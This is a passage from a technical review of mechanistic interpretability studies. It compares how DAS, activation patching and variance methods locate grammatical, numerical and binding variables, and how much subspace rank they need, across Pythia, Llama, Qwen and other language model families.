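DAS selectivity shrinks between 410M and 6.9B because the search gets better at producing the control task's arbitrary answers, "dog" and "give", while the effect on the real tasks stays about the same. Subtracting selectivity from the DAS effect gives a lower bound on the control effect at the sites where DAS does best on the real tasks. It is only a lower bound because selectivity is taken from the region where it is highest in each layer, which may be a different site. The bound is 2.1 at 14M, 6.3 at 410M and 7.5 at 6.9B.

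One likely reason is that wider vectors give the search more directions to choose from. Width can't be the only reason, though, since the bound is 7.4 at 1B and only 6.3 at 2.8B, the wider model. Arora and colleagues don't explain why access to the model's outputs during training should help DAS more at some sizes than at others.

In one of the long-distance tasks, the model has to continue "The fact that the brother said who the friend trusted" with "was", or with "the" if "that" replaces "who". DAS selectivity on this task falls with each increase in model size, from 2.66 at 31M to 0.43 at 6.9B, while accuracy rises from 0.54 to 0.90. The probe's selectivity is 1.90 at 31M and 2.04 at 6.9B. A decline in DAS selectivity is therefore poor evidence that larger models lose a variable or spread it over more dimensions.

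### Larger models give more confident answers

The log odds-ratio has a different problem. It grows with the model's confidence. Suppose one model prefers "is" to "are" by 9 to 1, and an exchange turns this into 1 to 9. The score is ln(9 × 9) = ln 81, about 4.4. If a second model starts at 99 to 1 and ends at 1 to 99, the score is ln 9,801, about 9.2. The exchange completely reverses the preference in both models, so the second subspace is no better than the first. Accuracy doesn't show the difference in confidence, because it counts a narrow preference for the right word the same as an overwhelming one.

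Tanyel and Ayvaz avoid this by dividing each effect by the effect of replacing the entire input. If the source sentence alone produces the reversed odds, both exchanges in the example score exactly 1. CausalGym's tables don't include the effect of replacing the entire input, but the whole-vector column is a rough substitute. The DAS effect is 2.8 times the whole-vector effect at 14M, 2.5 times at 410M and 2.4 times at 6.9B, and never more than 2.8 times. Most of the apparent growth in the DAS effect therefore disappears once we adjust for how strongly each model's output depends on the input.

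The averages also mix tasks that a model can do with tasks that it can't. The 14M model scores below 60% accuracy on 15 of the 29 tasks, and the 6.9B model on three. Some of the growth in the whole-vector effect therefore reflects small models failing at grammar.

### Stable and unstable tasks

The per-task results are more useful than the averages. The table below gives the DAS effect for five tasks at four sizes, with the whole-vector effect in brackets.

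| Choice of next word | 70M | 410M | 2.8B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "is" or "are" after "The guards behind the managers" | 5.83 (4.96) | 5.63 (5.09) | 6.21 (5.92) | 4.93 (4.56) |
| "ever" or "never" after "No consultant that has helped the taxi driver has" | 6.69 (2.64) | 12.12 (6.81) | 13.55 (6.93) | 14.01 (6.02) |
| "make" or "for" after "What the young man did", a long modifier and "was" | 5.57 (0.36) | 11.27 (3.58) | 12.06 (4.52) | 13.13 (5.31) |
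| "was" or "for" after "While the students dressed, the comedian who told bad jokes" | 12.97 (2.19) | 20.07 (3.29) | 11.22 (2.98) | 17.55 (2.55) |
| "him" or a full stop after "I know what" and four nested clauses | 4.05 (0.37) | 3.11 (0.33) | 4.73 (1.00) | 4.44 (0.32) |

Grammatical number is the most stable variable. Six tasks depend on it, three with verbs and three with "himself" or "themselves". In every model from 70M upwards, the DAS effect on these tasks is between 3.4 and 6.6, which is 0.9 to about 1.35 times the whole-vector effect. Intervening on one direction therefore has roughly the same effect as intervening on the whole vector, without the large excess that made other DAS results suspect. This holds from a model with 6 layers and a width of 512 to one with 32 layers and a width of 4,096, and it is the best evidence in CausalGym that models of different sizes hold the same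 variable in the same kind of subspace.

Results on the "ever" and "make" tasks change with model size, largely because larger models do the tasks better. On the "make" task, accuracy rises from 0.50 (chance) at 70M parameters to 0.96 at 6.9B, and the whole-vector effect rises with it. Small models haven't learned the distinction, so their results aren't evidence against universality.

The ten garden-path and clause-structure tasks cause most of the ups and downs in the overall DAS effect. Their average effect is 14.8 at 410M, 9.0 at 2.8B and 12.1 at 6.9B. The average over the other 19 tasks stays between 7.9 and 8.8 at every size from 410M upwards. In the garden-path example, the whole-vector effect has no comparable dip at 2.8B, so the dip probably comes more from the DAS search than from the models.

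The last task in the table shows that raw DAS scores can be misleading. No model gets more than 54% of the answers right, yet DAS has an effect of at least 2.5 in all nine. In the 1B model, its effect is 5.79, almost the same as the 5.81 on the guards and managers task, where that model's accuracy is 94%. The whole-vector effect is only 0.57 on the last task, compared with 4.91 on guards and managers. Judged by DAS scores alone, the two variables would seem equally present.

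### Equal scores can come from different places

Even the stable scores for grammatical number don't show that the variable is in a similar place in each model. Two four-layer models could get the same score even if the second moves the information to the last token two layers earlier. In the first, the exchange might have an effect of 6 at the subject in layers 1 to 3 and at the last token in layer 4. In the second, the effect might be 6 at the subject in layer 1 and at the last token in layers 2 to 4. Both would get an overall score of 6, because the best region at every layer has an effect of 6.

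Averaging over layers loses information too. A model with effects of 12, 12, 0 and 0 at its four layers would have the same score as either of these models, or as any model with an effect of 6 at every layer. Since a working variable must be present at every layer, the zeros might mean that one direction wasn't enough in the later layers, or that the search failed there.

### One direction for several constructions

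*Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* (Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald, 2025) keeps the position in the sentence and makes the test harder by requiring a direction to also work on constructions that were absent from its training data. In "I know who the man liked", "who" is the filler, which stands for the missing object of "liked", and the empty place after "liked" is the gap. The causal variable is whether the sentence contains a filler-gap dependency. After "liked", the model should therefore continue with a full stop if the sentence has "who", but with "him" if it has "that" instead.

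The study covers seven English constructions of this kind, including questions ("Who did the man like"), relative clauses, and clefts such as "It was the boy that the man liked". Each construction has four versions, which combine an animate or inanimate filler with one or two clauses. Boguraev and colleagues use CausalGym's settings to train rank-1 directions at every layer and at every position from the filler onwards. In their main experiment, they train each direction on six constructions and test it on all seven.

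They also test the directions on two unrelated tasks as controls. One is subject–verb agreement. The other has the same possible answers as the filler–gap sentences, a full stop or "him", but no filler. The choice depends only on whether the verb takes an object, as "liked" does and "ran" doesn't. A direction that merely made full stops more likely should work on this second task too. In the 1.4B model, the directions had a significantly larger effect on the seventh construction than on either control at every position of the one-clause sentences. The differences were also significant at these positions in the 2.8B and 6.9B models.

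The main text reports only the 1.4B results and describes the other sizes as "qualitatively similar". For all three models, the appendix gives regressions that predict the effect at each position from whether the tested construction was in the training set and whether the filler's animacy matched. The predicted effects below are sums of the coefficients for the one-clause sentences. "Familiar" means that the construction was in the training set and the animacy matched, and "new" means that neither was true.

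| Model | At the filler, familiar | At the filler, new | At the verb, familiar | At the verb, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | 4.04 | 0.54 | 11.55 | 6.77 |
| 2.8B | 4.15 | 0.65 | 10.47 | 5.15 |
| 6.9B | 4.01 | 0.39 | 11.80 | 6.50 |

The three models are similar in how much of the effect carries over to a new construction with different animacy, which is only 10% to 16% at the filler but 49% to 59% at the verb. All three therefore seem to start with a representation tied to the particular filler and form a more general one by the time they predict the next word.

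A second regression tests which grammatical similarities between two constructions help a direction transfer. The kind of phrase that contains the construction matters at every position in all three models, with coefficients of 2.06, 1.95 and 2.05 at the verb. Other factors are less consistent. For example, sharing a filler type has a significant effect at the verb only in the 2.8B model. Such differences are weak evidence that the models differ, because the test sets for the two larger models had 96 sentences and those for the 1.4B model had 400.

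Success on an untrained construction is better evidence for a shared variable than a high score on one task, because it is harder to explain by the power of the search. But the constructions share many words and answers, so the test is less demanding than it looks. Boguraev and colleagues also score each position by its best layer, so their comparison of sizes doesn't compare depth. They publish maps by layer only for the 1.4B model.

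### Depth changes with the number of layers

Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, address both weaknesses by studying the same seven constructions in Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B. They use activation patching, which needs no training because it exchanges the whole output of a layer, attention head or MLP, and they built a test set with an entirely separate vocabulary. Patching gave consistent results on familiar and new words, but DAS results fluctuated considerably on the new ones. The precise agreement between the three models in the regressions is therefore somewhat weaker evidence, since it comes from DAS directions tested on mostly familiar words.

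In the 1B model, a few attention heads in the middle layers carry information from the filler to the last token. The effect at that token rises sharply at about the eighth of 16 layers, a relative depth of 0.5. Each size has a similar mechanism, shared across the constructions and confined to a few components. But Kumon and Yanaka find that models with more layers transfer this information in earlier layers, so the relative depth is smaller in the 2.8B and 6.9B models than in the 1B.

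The two larger models look alike. Both have 32 layers, but the 6.9B model is 1.6 times as wide, so width seems to matter little for where the information moves. The number of layers is the more likely cause of the difference from the 1B model. Pythia 1.4B would be a good test, because it has the same width as the 1B model but 24 layers instead of 16. If the number of layers is the cause, the effect at the last token should rise at a relative depth below 0.5 in that model too.

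## Where the variables lie in different model families

Comparing models from other developers avoids the concern that the Pythia models share their training text, but these models differ in training data, vocabulary, width and number of layers all at once. A comparison across families can therefore show whether the variable appears at the same tokens and at a similar relative depth, but not what causes any difference.

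### One search in four models

The best-matched comparison is the multilingual study by Boguraev and colleagues, who ran the same rank-1 search in four models. Two of them, mGPT (1.3 billion parameters, 24 layers) and tiny-aya-base (3.4 billion, 36 layers), were designed to be multilingual and trained on text in 61 and more than 70 languages, respectively. The other two, Meta's Llama-3.2-1B (16 layers) and Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers), learned languages other than English from general web text.

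The study covers three variables, each at three positions in the sentence:

- Number, in sentences such as "The man near the cabinet". The positions are the subject, "near" and "the cabinet".
- Gender, in sentences such as "James lied because", which calls for "he". The positions are the name, the verb and "because".
- Filler-gap dependency, in sentences such as "I know what she saw". The positions are "what" or "that", "she" and "saw".

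The experiments cover fifteen languages, but not every language suits every variable. Chinese, for example, has no grammatical number. Twelve languages are used for number, thirteen for gender and seven for filler-gap sentences. Finding a separate direction for each combination of model, language, variable, position and layer takes just under 10,000 searches.

Unlike the small Pythia models, all four models are good at these tasks. They score at least 90% on 115 of the 128 combinations of model, language and construction, and below 80% on only one, Llama-3.2-1B with Bulgarian number agreement. A low search score is therefore unlikely to mean that the model never learned the distinction.

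In all four models, including one with 16 layers and one with 36, the three variables move through the same positions in the same order. Exchanging the direction works at the first position in early layers, at the middle position in middle layers, and at the last position in late layers.

### Controls that test the direction

Boguraev and colleagues also use the arbitrary answers "dog" and "give", translated into each language. Unlike CausalGym, they train each direction on the real answers and use the arbitrary ones only to test it. A direction that changes "is" to "are" should have little effect on the choice between "dog" and "give". A second control tests each direction on the other two constructions, where it should also have little effect.

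Passing these controls shows that a direction is specific to its task. The study has no baseline from untrained copies of the models, however.

Transfer between languages compensates for much of this weakness. A direction trained on English sentences also works in other languages, although most of the words are new and some of the languages use another script. In every model and at every position, the effect on the same construction in other languages was significantly larger than the effect on either control. In the experiments with untrained networks, a powerful search stopped working when the test used new names. A direction that did not reflect a learned variable would probably not carry over from "he" and "she" to the Bulgarian "той" and "тя".

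The direction might instead match up translations of the same words and have nothing to do with syntax. To test this, the researchers kept the sentences and changed the answers, for example from "is" and "are" to "has" and "have". For number, transfer between languages remained significantly above both controls in all four models. For filler-gap sentences, it was above the other-constructions control at all twelve combinations of model and position, but above the arbitrary-answers control at only four, none of them in mGPT. The filler-gap test was weak because it covered only seven languages, but the evidence for a shared abstract variable is still clearly stronger for number.

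In all four models, transfer is also stronger between languages with similar syntax, at all nine positions. This pattern concerns languages within each model, so it doesn't show that a direction from mGPT corresponds to one in Llama. It is still a similarity between the four models that competence at the tasks doesn't guarantee.

### The missing effect of size

Boguraev and colleagues expected smaller models to share more between languages because they have fewer parameters. They regressed transfer strength on the syntactic distance between two languages, model size and the interaction between distance and size. Size had no significant main effect at any position.

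This is weaker evidence of similarity than it sounds, because the regression gives each model its own baseline, so the effect of size rests on only four models, two with a little over one billion parameters and two with a little over three. At the last position in the number sentences, the standardised coefficients for size and distance are similar in magnitude, at 0.48 and −0.43. The coefficient for distance is highly significant and the one for size isn't, because there are many pairs of languages but few models. The estimate for size is positive at all six positions in the number and gender sentences, ranging from 0.27 to 0.55. With more models, an effect of size might well appear, in the opposite direction from the one the researchers expected.

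Size did interact with distance at three positions. There, syntactic distance reduced transfer somewhat more in the larger models.

The regression and the significance tests use only the best layer at each position, so they provide no evidence about depth. The evidence on location is the path itself, and it is unclear how much we can infer from it.

### Why the order of positions is nearly guaranteed

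In all of these models, attention lets each token's vector take in information from earlier tokens but never from later ones. The model predicts the next word from the last token's vector alone. These two facts fix most of the information's path before any training.

If the base is "The man near the cabinet" and the source is "The men near the cabinet", the vector at "cabinet" before the first layer is the same in both runs, because it depends only on the word and its position. In the formula for the exchange, s − b is therefore zero, so exchanging a subspace of any rank there can't have an effect. After the last layer, the vectors at "cabinet" differ, but the vector at "man" no longer affects the verb, so an exchange at "man" can't have an effect either.

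The variable therefore has to start at the subject and end at the last token in every such model that gets the verb right. A map of DAS scores over layers and positions would have the same two empty corners in an untrained network. Models may agree on positions much more than on layers because the sentence determines where the variable enters and where the model must use it, but nothing similar determines the layer at which it moves.

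One thing that can still differ between models is the layer at which the variable moves from the subject to the last token. In a model with 24 layers, grammatical number could reach the last token at layer 4 or at layer 20, a relative depth of 0.17 or 0.83. In both cases, an exchange would work at the subject in the early layers and at the last token in the late ones.

The last token can also attend directly to "men", so the variable need not pass through "near". The response of all four models to an exchange at the middle position is therefore more informative than the results at either end. But the multilingual study doesn't report whole-vector exchanges, so the search may have found a pathway through "near" that the models don't use.

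Relative depth may not be the right scale for comparing the models. If all four moved number to the last token exactly halfway up, the effect there would rise at layer 12 in mGPT, 18 in tiny-aya-base, 8 in Llama-3.2-1B and 14 in Llama-3.2-3B. If the move instead always took eight layers, because a model needs a fixed number of steps to prepare it, the relative depths would be 0.33, 0.22, 0.50 and 0.29, even though the move took the same number of layers in every model. Kumon and Yanaka found that deeper Pythia models move the filler-gap information at a smaller relative depth, which is closer to the second case.

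### Comparing quantities in Qwen3 and Olmo 3

Model families can also agree in which variables their models use. In *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026) asked models questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" A model could answer this in at least two ways. It could convert both lengths to a common unit and compare the results, or it could compare the numerals and the units separately and weigh one comparison against the other. In the second method, on a base-10 logarithmic scale, 110 exceeds 1.2 by 1.96 and a metre exceeds a centimetre by 2, so 1.2 m is larger by 0.04.

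The researchers used DAS to test both accounts, each of which has two variables. In the second account, an intervention takes the difference between the numerals from one source sentence and the difference between the units from another, and the sum of these differences determines the expected answer. Chance is an IIA of 0.5.

This test covered three Qwen3 base models (4B, 8B and 14B), two Olmo 3 base models (7B and 32B) and one instruction-tuned Qwen3 model. The two differences scored higher than the two converted lengths at most layers in every model. The ranking of the candidate variables stayed the same across models although IIA varied, and even though Qwen3 mostly splits numbers into single digits and Olmo 3 splits them into groups of up to three.

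The models' ordinary answers support the same ranking. Sasaki and colleagues first predicted each model's preference from the true difference between the two lengths, then measured how much of the remaining variation other features could explain. Coarse versions of the two differences explained 40% to 47% of that variation in the Qwen3 base models, 50% in both Olmo 3 models and 60% in the instruction-tuned model. The converted lengths explained at most 2%. This ranking is more trustworthy than a single high IIA because every candidate benefits from the same search. This matters because the search exchanges 1,024 dimensions in total, and even the lower-ranked candidates scored above chance.

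The study provides less evidence about location. In Qwen3-4B-Base, the researchers searched over tokens and found the strongest effects at the last token of the second unit, the "m" of "1.2 m", which is the first point at which both quantities are available to the model. The prompt continues with "The answer is", so the model could have made the comparison later, which makes the early position an informative finding about this model. When comparing models, however, the researchers used that token throughout and varied only the layer, so they assumed, without testing, that the same token was the right one for every model.

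In the same study, the best layer changed with the random starting point of the search. The researchers ran the search in Qwen3-4B-Base from three starting points and reported IIA at layers 8, 12, 16 and 20. IIA was highest at layer 20 in one run (0.955) and at layer 16 in the other two (0.928 and 0.939). The model has 36 layers, so the best relative depth varied between 0.44 and 0.56 with the same model, data and variable. At layer 20, IIA ranged from 0.917 to 0.955 across the three runs, a wider gap than between layers 16 and 20 in any single run. A difference of a tenth of the depth between two models' best layers may therefore come from the starting point alone.

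### Subspaces found by variance

Two other studies from 2026 give depths for several families, but neither uses DAS. Both look for the directions along which a model's vectors vary most over a set of inputs, without using the model's output to choose them. Suppose the vectors vary by 10 units along a direction that later layers don't use, and by 1 unit along another that determines the answer. A search by variance picks the first direction, while DAS picks the second. But because DAS looks for directions that change the output, it can build one out of a dormant pathway, which a search that never uses the output can't do. Since the two kinds of method have different faults, agreement between them would be informative.

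Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Structured Representations Support Flexible In-Context Inference in Large Language Models*, gave models a reverse-dictionary task. Each prompt contains up to 48 descriptions with the matching words, such as "dried grape" and "raisin", and ends with a new description. The object described at the end varies across more than a thousand possibilities. The researchers recorded the vector at the last token for each object and found the directions that account for 95% of the variance at each layer. They then measured how much these directions overlap from one layer to the next.

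The directions change quickly in the early layers, then stay much the same from some layer on. The researchers extracted the subspace that these later layers share. This stable range starts at layer 38 of 80 in Llama-3.1-70B and at layer 16 of 32 in two 8B Llama models, which are relative depths of 0.48 and 0.50. In Qwen2.5, it starts at layer 50 of 64 in the 32B model, 22 of 28 in the 7B and 32 of 36 in the 3B, which are relative depths of 0.78, 0.79 and 0.89.

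The results are similar across the Llama models and across the two larger Qwen models, but they differ widely between the families. The Llama result also fits the fraction account better than the account based on a fixed number of steps, because the 70B model reaches this point after more than twice as many layers as the 8B models.

A stable arrangement begins at these depths, but the model may rely on it at different ones. In Llama-3.1-70B the two depths are close. Xu and colleagues replaced the descriptions in the examples with wrong ones, then restored only the subspace from a correct run. Doing this at about layer 40 recovered 91% of the lost performance, measured in log probability. When they changed the final description instead, restoring the subspace at layer 42 recovered 98%. Restoring subspaces of the same size in random directions recovered much less.

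The smaller models gave less clear results, and in Qwen2.5-3B random subspaces often did at least as well as the one the researchers found. The subspace they found has about 1,537 dimensions in a vector of 2,048, so a random one of that size also contains most of the vector. The figure of 0.89 is therefore poor evidence about where any particular variable lies in that model.

The researchers also exchanged the outputs of single attention heads, which requires no choice of subspace. The heads that carry information from the examples were mostly in the early-to-middle layers of the 8B Llama models and in the middle-to-late layers of the Qwen models. This difference doesn't come from any fault in the variance method, so it makes the gap between the families more credible.

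In *Beyond Language*, Yuan and Su (2026) looked for subspaces that hold a piece of reasoning regardless of how the text expresses it. They wrote out 18 concepts, such as "if P then Q; P; therefore Q", in English, Chinese, French, Python, mathematical notation and a structured list of steps, with three examples of each. At every layer of five models, they tested whether the last-token vectors were more similar for texts with the same concept than for texts with different ones.

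This similarity peaks at layer 19 of 48 in GPT-2 XL, 21 of 36 in Qwen2.5-3B, 13 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B, 8 of 32 in Mistral-7B and 9 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B. These relative depths range from 0.25 to 0.58, though Yuan and Su describe them all as middle layers. A second measure, the share of units that respond about equally to all six forms, peaks slightly later in every model, and the order of the models is almost the same. Its peaks are at relative depths of 0.31 in Llama, 0.34 in Mistral, 0.48 in GPT-2 XL, and 0.54 and 0.61 in the two Qwen models.

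Even at these peaks, similarity correlates only weakly with shared concept (at most 0.10 to 0.20), while its correlation with shared form reaches 0.43 to 0.53. To isolate the concept, the researchers averaged the vectors for each concept and kept the ten directions along which the averages differ most.

Their intervention exchanges these ten directions between two forms of the same concept, for example from English into mathematical notation. On average, 90% to 96% of the model's ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. Unlike in an ordinary interchange test, success here means that the output doesn't change, so an exchange with no effect would get a perfect score. Exchanging ten random directions preserved about 99% of the tokens. Yuan and Su point out that removing their ten directions does change the output, so the directions have some effect, and that exchanging the ten directions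 of greatest overall variance preserves only 60% to 74%. But the test can't show that the subspace controls which concept the model uses, as swapping one concept for another might have done.

### The depths side by side

The table lists these results alongside two earlier ones from Pythia. A reported layer is evidence of where a variable lies only if the researchers compared several layers. Sutter and colleagues, for example, looked only at the middle layer of their Pythia models. If four more studies did the same, they would appear to agree on a depth of 0.5 without having tested any other.

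| Study | Variable | Models | Method | Rank | Best relative depth | Layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boguraev and colleagues | Number, gender, filler-gap | mGPT, tiny-aya-base, Llama-3.2 1B and 3B | DAS | 1 | Early at the first position, late at the last | Searched |
| Sasaki and colleagues | Differences in numeral and unit | Qwen3-4B-Base | DAS | 512 per variable | 0.44 to 0.56 | Searched, among four reported layers |
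| Kumon and Yanaka | Filler-gap | Pythia 1B | Activation patching | Whole outputs | 0.5 at the last token, lower in larger models | Searched |
| Sutter and colleagues | Order of names | Pythia 31M to 410M | DAS, linear and flexible maps | Half the width | 0.5 | Chosen beforehand |
| Xu and colleagues | Object described | Llama 3 and 3.1 | Variance | 1,180 to 1,250 | From 0.48 to 0.50 upwards | Searched |
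| Xu and colleagues | Object described | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B, 32B | Variance | 1,221 to 1,537 | From 0.78 to 0.89 upwards | Searched |
| Yuan and Su | Reasoning concept | GPT-2 XL | Variance | 10 | 0.40 | Searched |
| Yuan and Su | Reasoning concept | Qwen2.5 3B, 7B | Variance | 10 | 0.58, 0.46 | Searched |
| Yuan and Su | Reasoning concept | Mistral-7B, Llama-3.1-8B | Variance | 10 | 0.25, 0.28 | Searched |

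The column of depths combines the start of a stable range, the peak of a similarity measure and the peak of a causal effect. The variables also differ between studies, so only comparisons within a study can separate the effect of the model from that of the task. The two variance studies have three models in common, and both put Llama-3.1-8B first, Qwen2.5-7B second and Qwen2.5-3B last. The gap between the first two is 0.29 in one study and 0.18 in the other, both larger than the shift that a new starting point produced in the quantity experiments.

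This counts against the idea that every family holds its variables at the same relative depth, but it is compatible with a weaker pattern in which related models agree and families differ. The variables lie only one layer apart in Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, which come from different companies but have the same number of layers. GPT-2 XL doesn't fit neatly into either group, and with only one or two models per family, it is hard to tell a family trait from chance.

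Grammatical variables may behave differently from the contents of a description or a line of reasoning. Grammatical number is available as soon as the model reads "men", whereas the object in the reversed dictionary depends on a whole description and the examples before it. The existing DAS studies can't settle whether the gap between Llama and Qwen extends to number, because the multilingual study has no Qwen model. A rank-1 search for number in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, over all layers and positions and with several starting points, would settle this. If the gap of 0.2 to 0.3 of model depth is general, number should reach the last token in Qwen, which has 28 layers, six to eight layers later than it would at Llama's relative depth.

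## How many dimensions the variables need

Most of the studies so far fixed the rank before searching. Arora et al. and Boguraev et al. exchanged one direction, and Sutter et al. exchanged half the layer. Such studies can show that a subspace of the chosen size works, but not how many dimensions a variable needs. Other researchers have varied the rank, learned it during training or derived it from the activations, and their answers range from 1 to about 400 dimensions.

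### What a rank sweep can show

A rank sweep repeats the search at one site with 1, 2, 4, 8 and more dimensions and records the effect each time. If the exchange succeeds at rank 4, four dimensions are enough for that variable at that site, on those sentences. A failure at rank 3 doesn't show that the model needs four, because gradient descent may have missed a three-dimensional subspace that works. Wu and colleagues give two more reasons why a failed search proves little: the model may encode the variable non-linearly, or the researchers may have tested the wrong causal model.

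A sweep over ranks can reveal a failed search, because the best possible score on the training pairs can't fall as the rank rises. If there are 200 pairs and the vector has 2,048 dimensions, the 200 differences s − b span at most 200 dimensions. There are therefore always directions in which no pair differs, and adding one of them to the subspace leaves every exchange unchanged. If the training score is lower at rank 8 than at rank 4, the search failed to find the best rank-8 subspace. On new sentences, the score can drop even when the search succeeds, because the extra dimensions may have fitted chance features of the training pairs.

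The rank we should expect depends on how many values the variable can take. For each value, we can average the model's vectors over all sentences in which the variable has that value. A variable with m values has m such averages, and m − 1 difference vectors lead from the first average to the others, so the averages span at most m − 1 dimensions. For example, two averages lie on a line and three lie in a plane. If the rest of the vector doesn't depend on the variable, exchanging those m − 1 dimensions should be enough to change the variable's value.

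For grammatical number, m − 1 is 1, so the rank-1 studies tested only the rank that this argument predicts. Their success fits the low-rank hypothesis but is not evidence about variables with more than two values.

A model can also use fewer than m − 1 dimensions. Suppose it stores a variable's three values at positions x = 0, 1 and 2 along one direction, and a later layer gives the three possible answers scores of 0, x − 0.5 and 2x − 2. At x = 0 the scores are 0, −0.5 and −2, so the first answer scores highest. At x = 1 they are 0, 0.5 and 0, so the second does, and at x = 2 they are 0, 1.5 and 2, so the third does. The same construction works for any number of values.

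A variable with m values could need anywhere from 1 to m − 1 dimensions. If a search returns a subspace with more than m − 1, the model may encode the variable differently in different sentences, the subspace may also encode something else, or the search may have used more dimensions than necessary. This reasoning assumes a linear map, since a non-linear one can pack any amount of information into a single coordinate.

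### One to four dimensions in three families

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* has the most direct sweep. Each item gives an object one colour in reality and another in a painting, a dream, someone's belief or some other situation, then mentions the object again. For example, a cup might be blue in reality and green in a painting. The causal variable is which situation the model reads the colour from. The exchange happens at the object's last mention, and the score is the share of new items on which the model then gives the colour from the other situation.

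In one run on Qwen2.5-3B, the score was 0.883 at rank 1, 0.967 at rank 2 and 1.000 at ranks 4, 8 and 16. Over three runs, the rank-1 score averaged 0.96 and ranged from 0.88 to 1.00. A rank of 1 or 2 was enough for a score of at least 0.9 in every run, and a rank of 2 to 4 was enough for full control. Pythia-2.8B and Falcon3-3B, each tested in a single run, scored 1.00 at rank 1. Qwen's best run also scored 1.00 at rank 1, so there is no good evidence that Qwen needs more dimensions than the other two models.

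The baselines are high. A random direction scored about 0.58 in Qwen, and the rank-1 baselines were 0.58 in Pythia and 0.70 in Falcon3. The paper attributes this to colour information leaking through any direction, which is hard to reconcile with another of its experiments, where eight random directions scored only 0.28 to 0.38. The models may have been likely to give the target colour on many of these items anyway. With baselines this high, the learned subspace could add at most 0.42 in Qwen and Pythia and 0.30 in Falcon3.

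The results show agreement between the three models only in rank, not in layer. The researchers located Qwen's layer by experiment and found the largest effect at layer 34 of 36, a relative depth of 0.94. For the other two models, they used a rule of thumb that picks a layer a little past the middle, which gave layer 19 of 32 in Pythia and 13 of 22 in Falcon3. The study doesn't show whether those layers are the best ones, or whether the rank would be the same at other layers.

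A subspace that carried the colour itself could also have produced high scores. With four colours, it might have needed three dimensions, close to what the sweep found in Qwen. To test this, the researchers used a source sentence whose painting was a different colour from the one in the base sentence. In Qwen2.5-3B and two larger Qwen models, the output changed to the colour of the base's own painting, and the source's colour appeared in at most 13% of cases. The subspace therefore mostly selects a situation rather than carrying the colour itself.

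### The rank grows with the breadth of the test

In the same study, the researchers trained a subspace on one type of situation, such as "if things were different", and applied it unchanged to beliefs, past events and paintings. They scored transfer on a scale where 0 is the effect of a random subspace and 1 is the effect on the type used in training. At rank 4, transfer was 0.79 in Qwen, 0.82 in Pythia and 0.71 in Falcon3, and doubling the rank changed these figures by at most about 0.06. At rank 2, transfer was lower than at rank 4 by 0.14 in Qwen and 0.22 in Pythia, but slightly higher in Falcon3, at 0.75.

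Pythia thus needs one dimension to control a single type of situation, and about four for a subspace that works equally well across types. The activations suggest a similar number. Comparing ten types of situation with reality gives ten difference vectors, and their effective rank was only about 4 to 5 in all three families. Because these vectors could have spanned ten dimensions, this result is better evidence for low-rank encoding than the rank-1 successes.

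A small subspace may also control only one use of a variable. In another experiment, the prompt contained a rule that assigned blue and green objects to Anna and red and brown ones to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed the person who was assigned the object. A subspace trained to change the person always did so, and also changed the reported colour in 32% of cases. The two subspaces point in largely different directions. The two uses were less separate in Falcon3, where the subspace trained to change the reported colour also changed the person in 49% of cases. Pythia couldn't apply the rule.

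So a rank of 4 means that four dimensions are enough to control one kind of answer that depends on the cup's colour. The model's full representation of the colour may take up more dimensions, because other uses of the same fact may depend on other directions, which a sweep that scores only one kind of answer would miss.

### Seven values along one direction

Order has more than two possible values but seems to need very few dimensions. In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) gave models lists of seven objects in seven boxes ("The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M, ...") and then asked what one of the boxes contained. The variable is that box's place in the list.

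The researchers collected the vectors at the box's name in the question from 1,000 prompts and found the directions along which they varied most. In the middle layers, the boxes lay in order along the first of these directions. Moving the vector for the first box one step along it made Llama2-7B answer with the second object, moving it two steps gave the third, and so on. The steps didn't match the boxes perfectly. In one example, steps one to six gave "stone", "map", "map", "string", "watch" and "meat", skipping the fourth object, "coat".

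The direction might have encoded the position of the words in the text rather than the order of the boxes. To test this, Dai and colleagues put filler phrases of different lengths before the list, which moves all the boxes later in the text without changing their order. The coordinate along the direction still correlated strongly with order and hardly at all with filler length.

The same pattern appears in Llama3-8B, Qwen1.5-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Float-7B, a fine-tuned model. Seven values could span up to m − 1 = 6 dimensions, so these models use fewer than they might. Order is a favourable case, though, because its values already form a line. Names and colours have no natural order, so there is no reason to expect them to fit along one direction as easily.

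In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied the vectors that connect an entity with its attribute. Mixtures of valid vectors were often valid too, which suggests a continuous space, but models had trouble telling nearby vectors apart. A single dimension can represent seven boxes if their values are far enough apart, but presumably not seven hundred.

The entity-order result is weaker than a rank sweep in two ways. First, Dai and colleagues pushed the vector along a direction instead of exchanging its contents with those of another input. Their published formula also multiplies the vector's existing component in the subspace, by four in Llama2-7B, which could take it beyond anything that real text produces. Second, they held another direction at a fixed value during the edits. The experiment shows that one direction has a strong and orderly effect,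 but it doesn't rule out that the model uses others.

A model may also not use the same subspace for every text. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) examines a subspace that holds both an entity's index and the index of the relation that links it to an attribute. The position of this subspace varies between contexts, although the mappings between contexts follow a consistent pattern. A model could therefore use two dimensions in any one context and many more across all contexts, in which case a study built on one template would find only the smaller number.

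### Subspaces of 64 dimensions and more

Some published subspaces are much larger. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to add three numbers between 1 and 10. It then used DAS to look for the individual numbers, the sums of two numbers and the total in subspaces of 64, 128 and 256 dimensions. The results were much the same at all three sizes.

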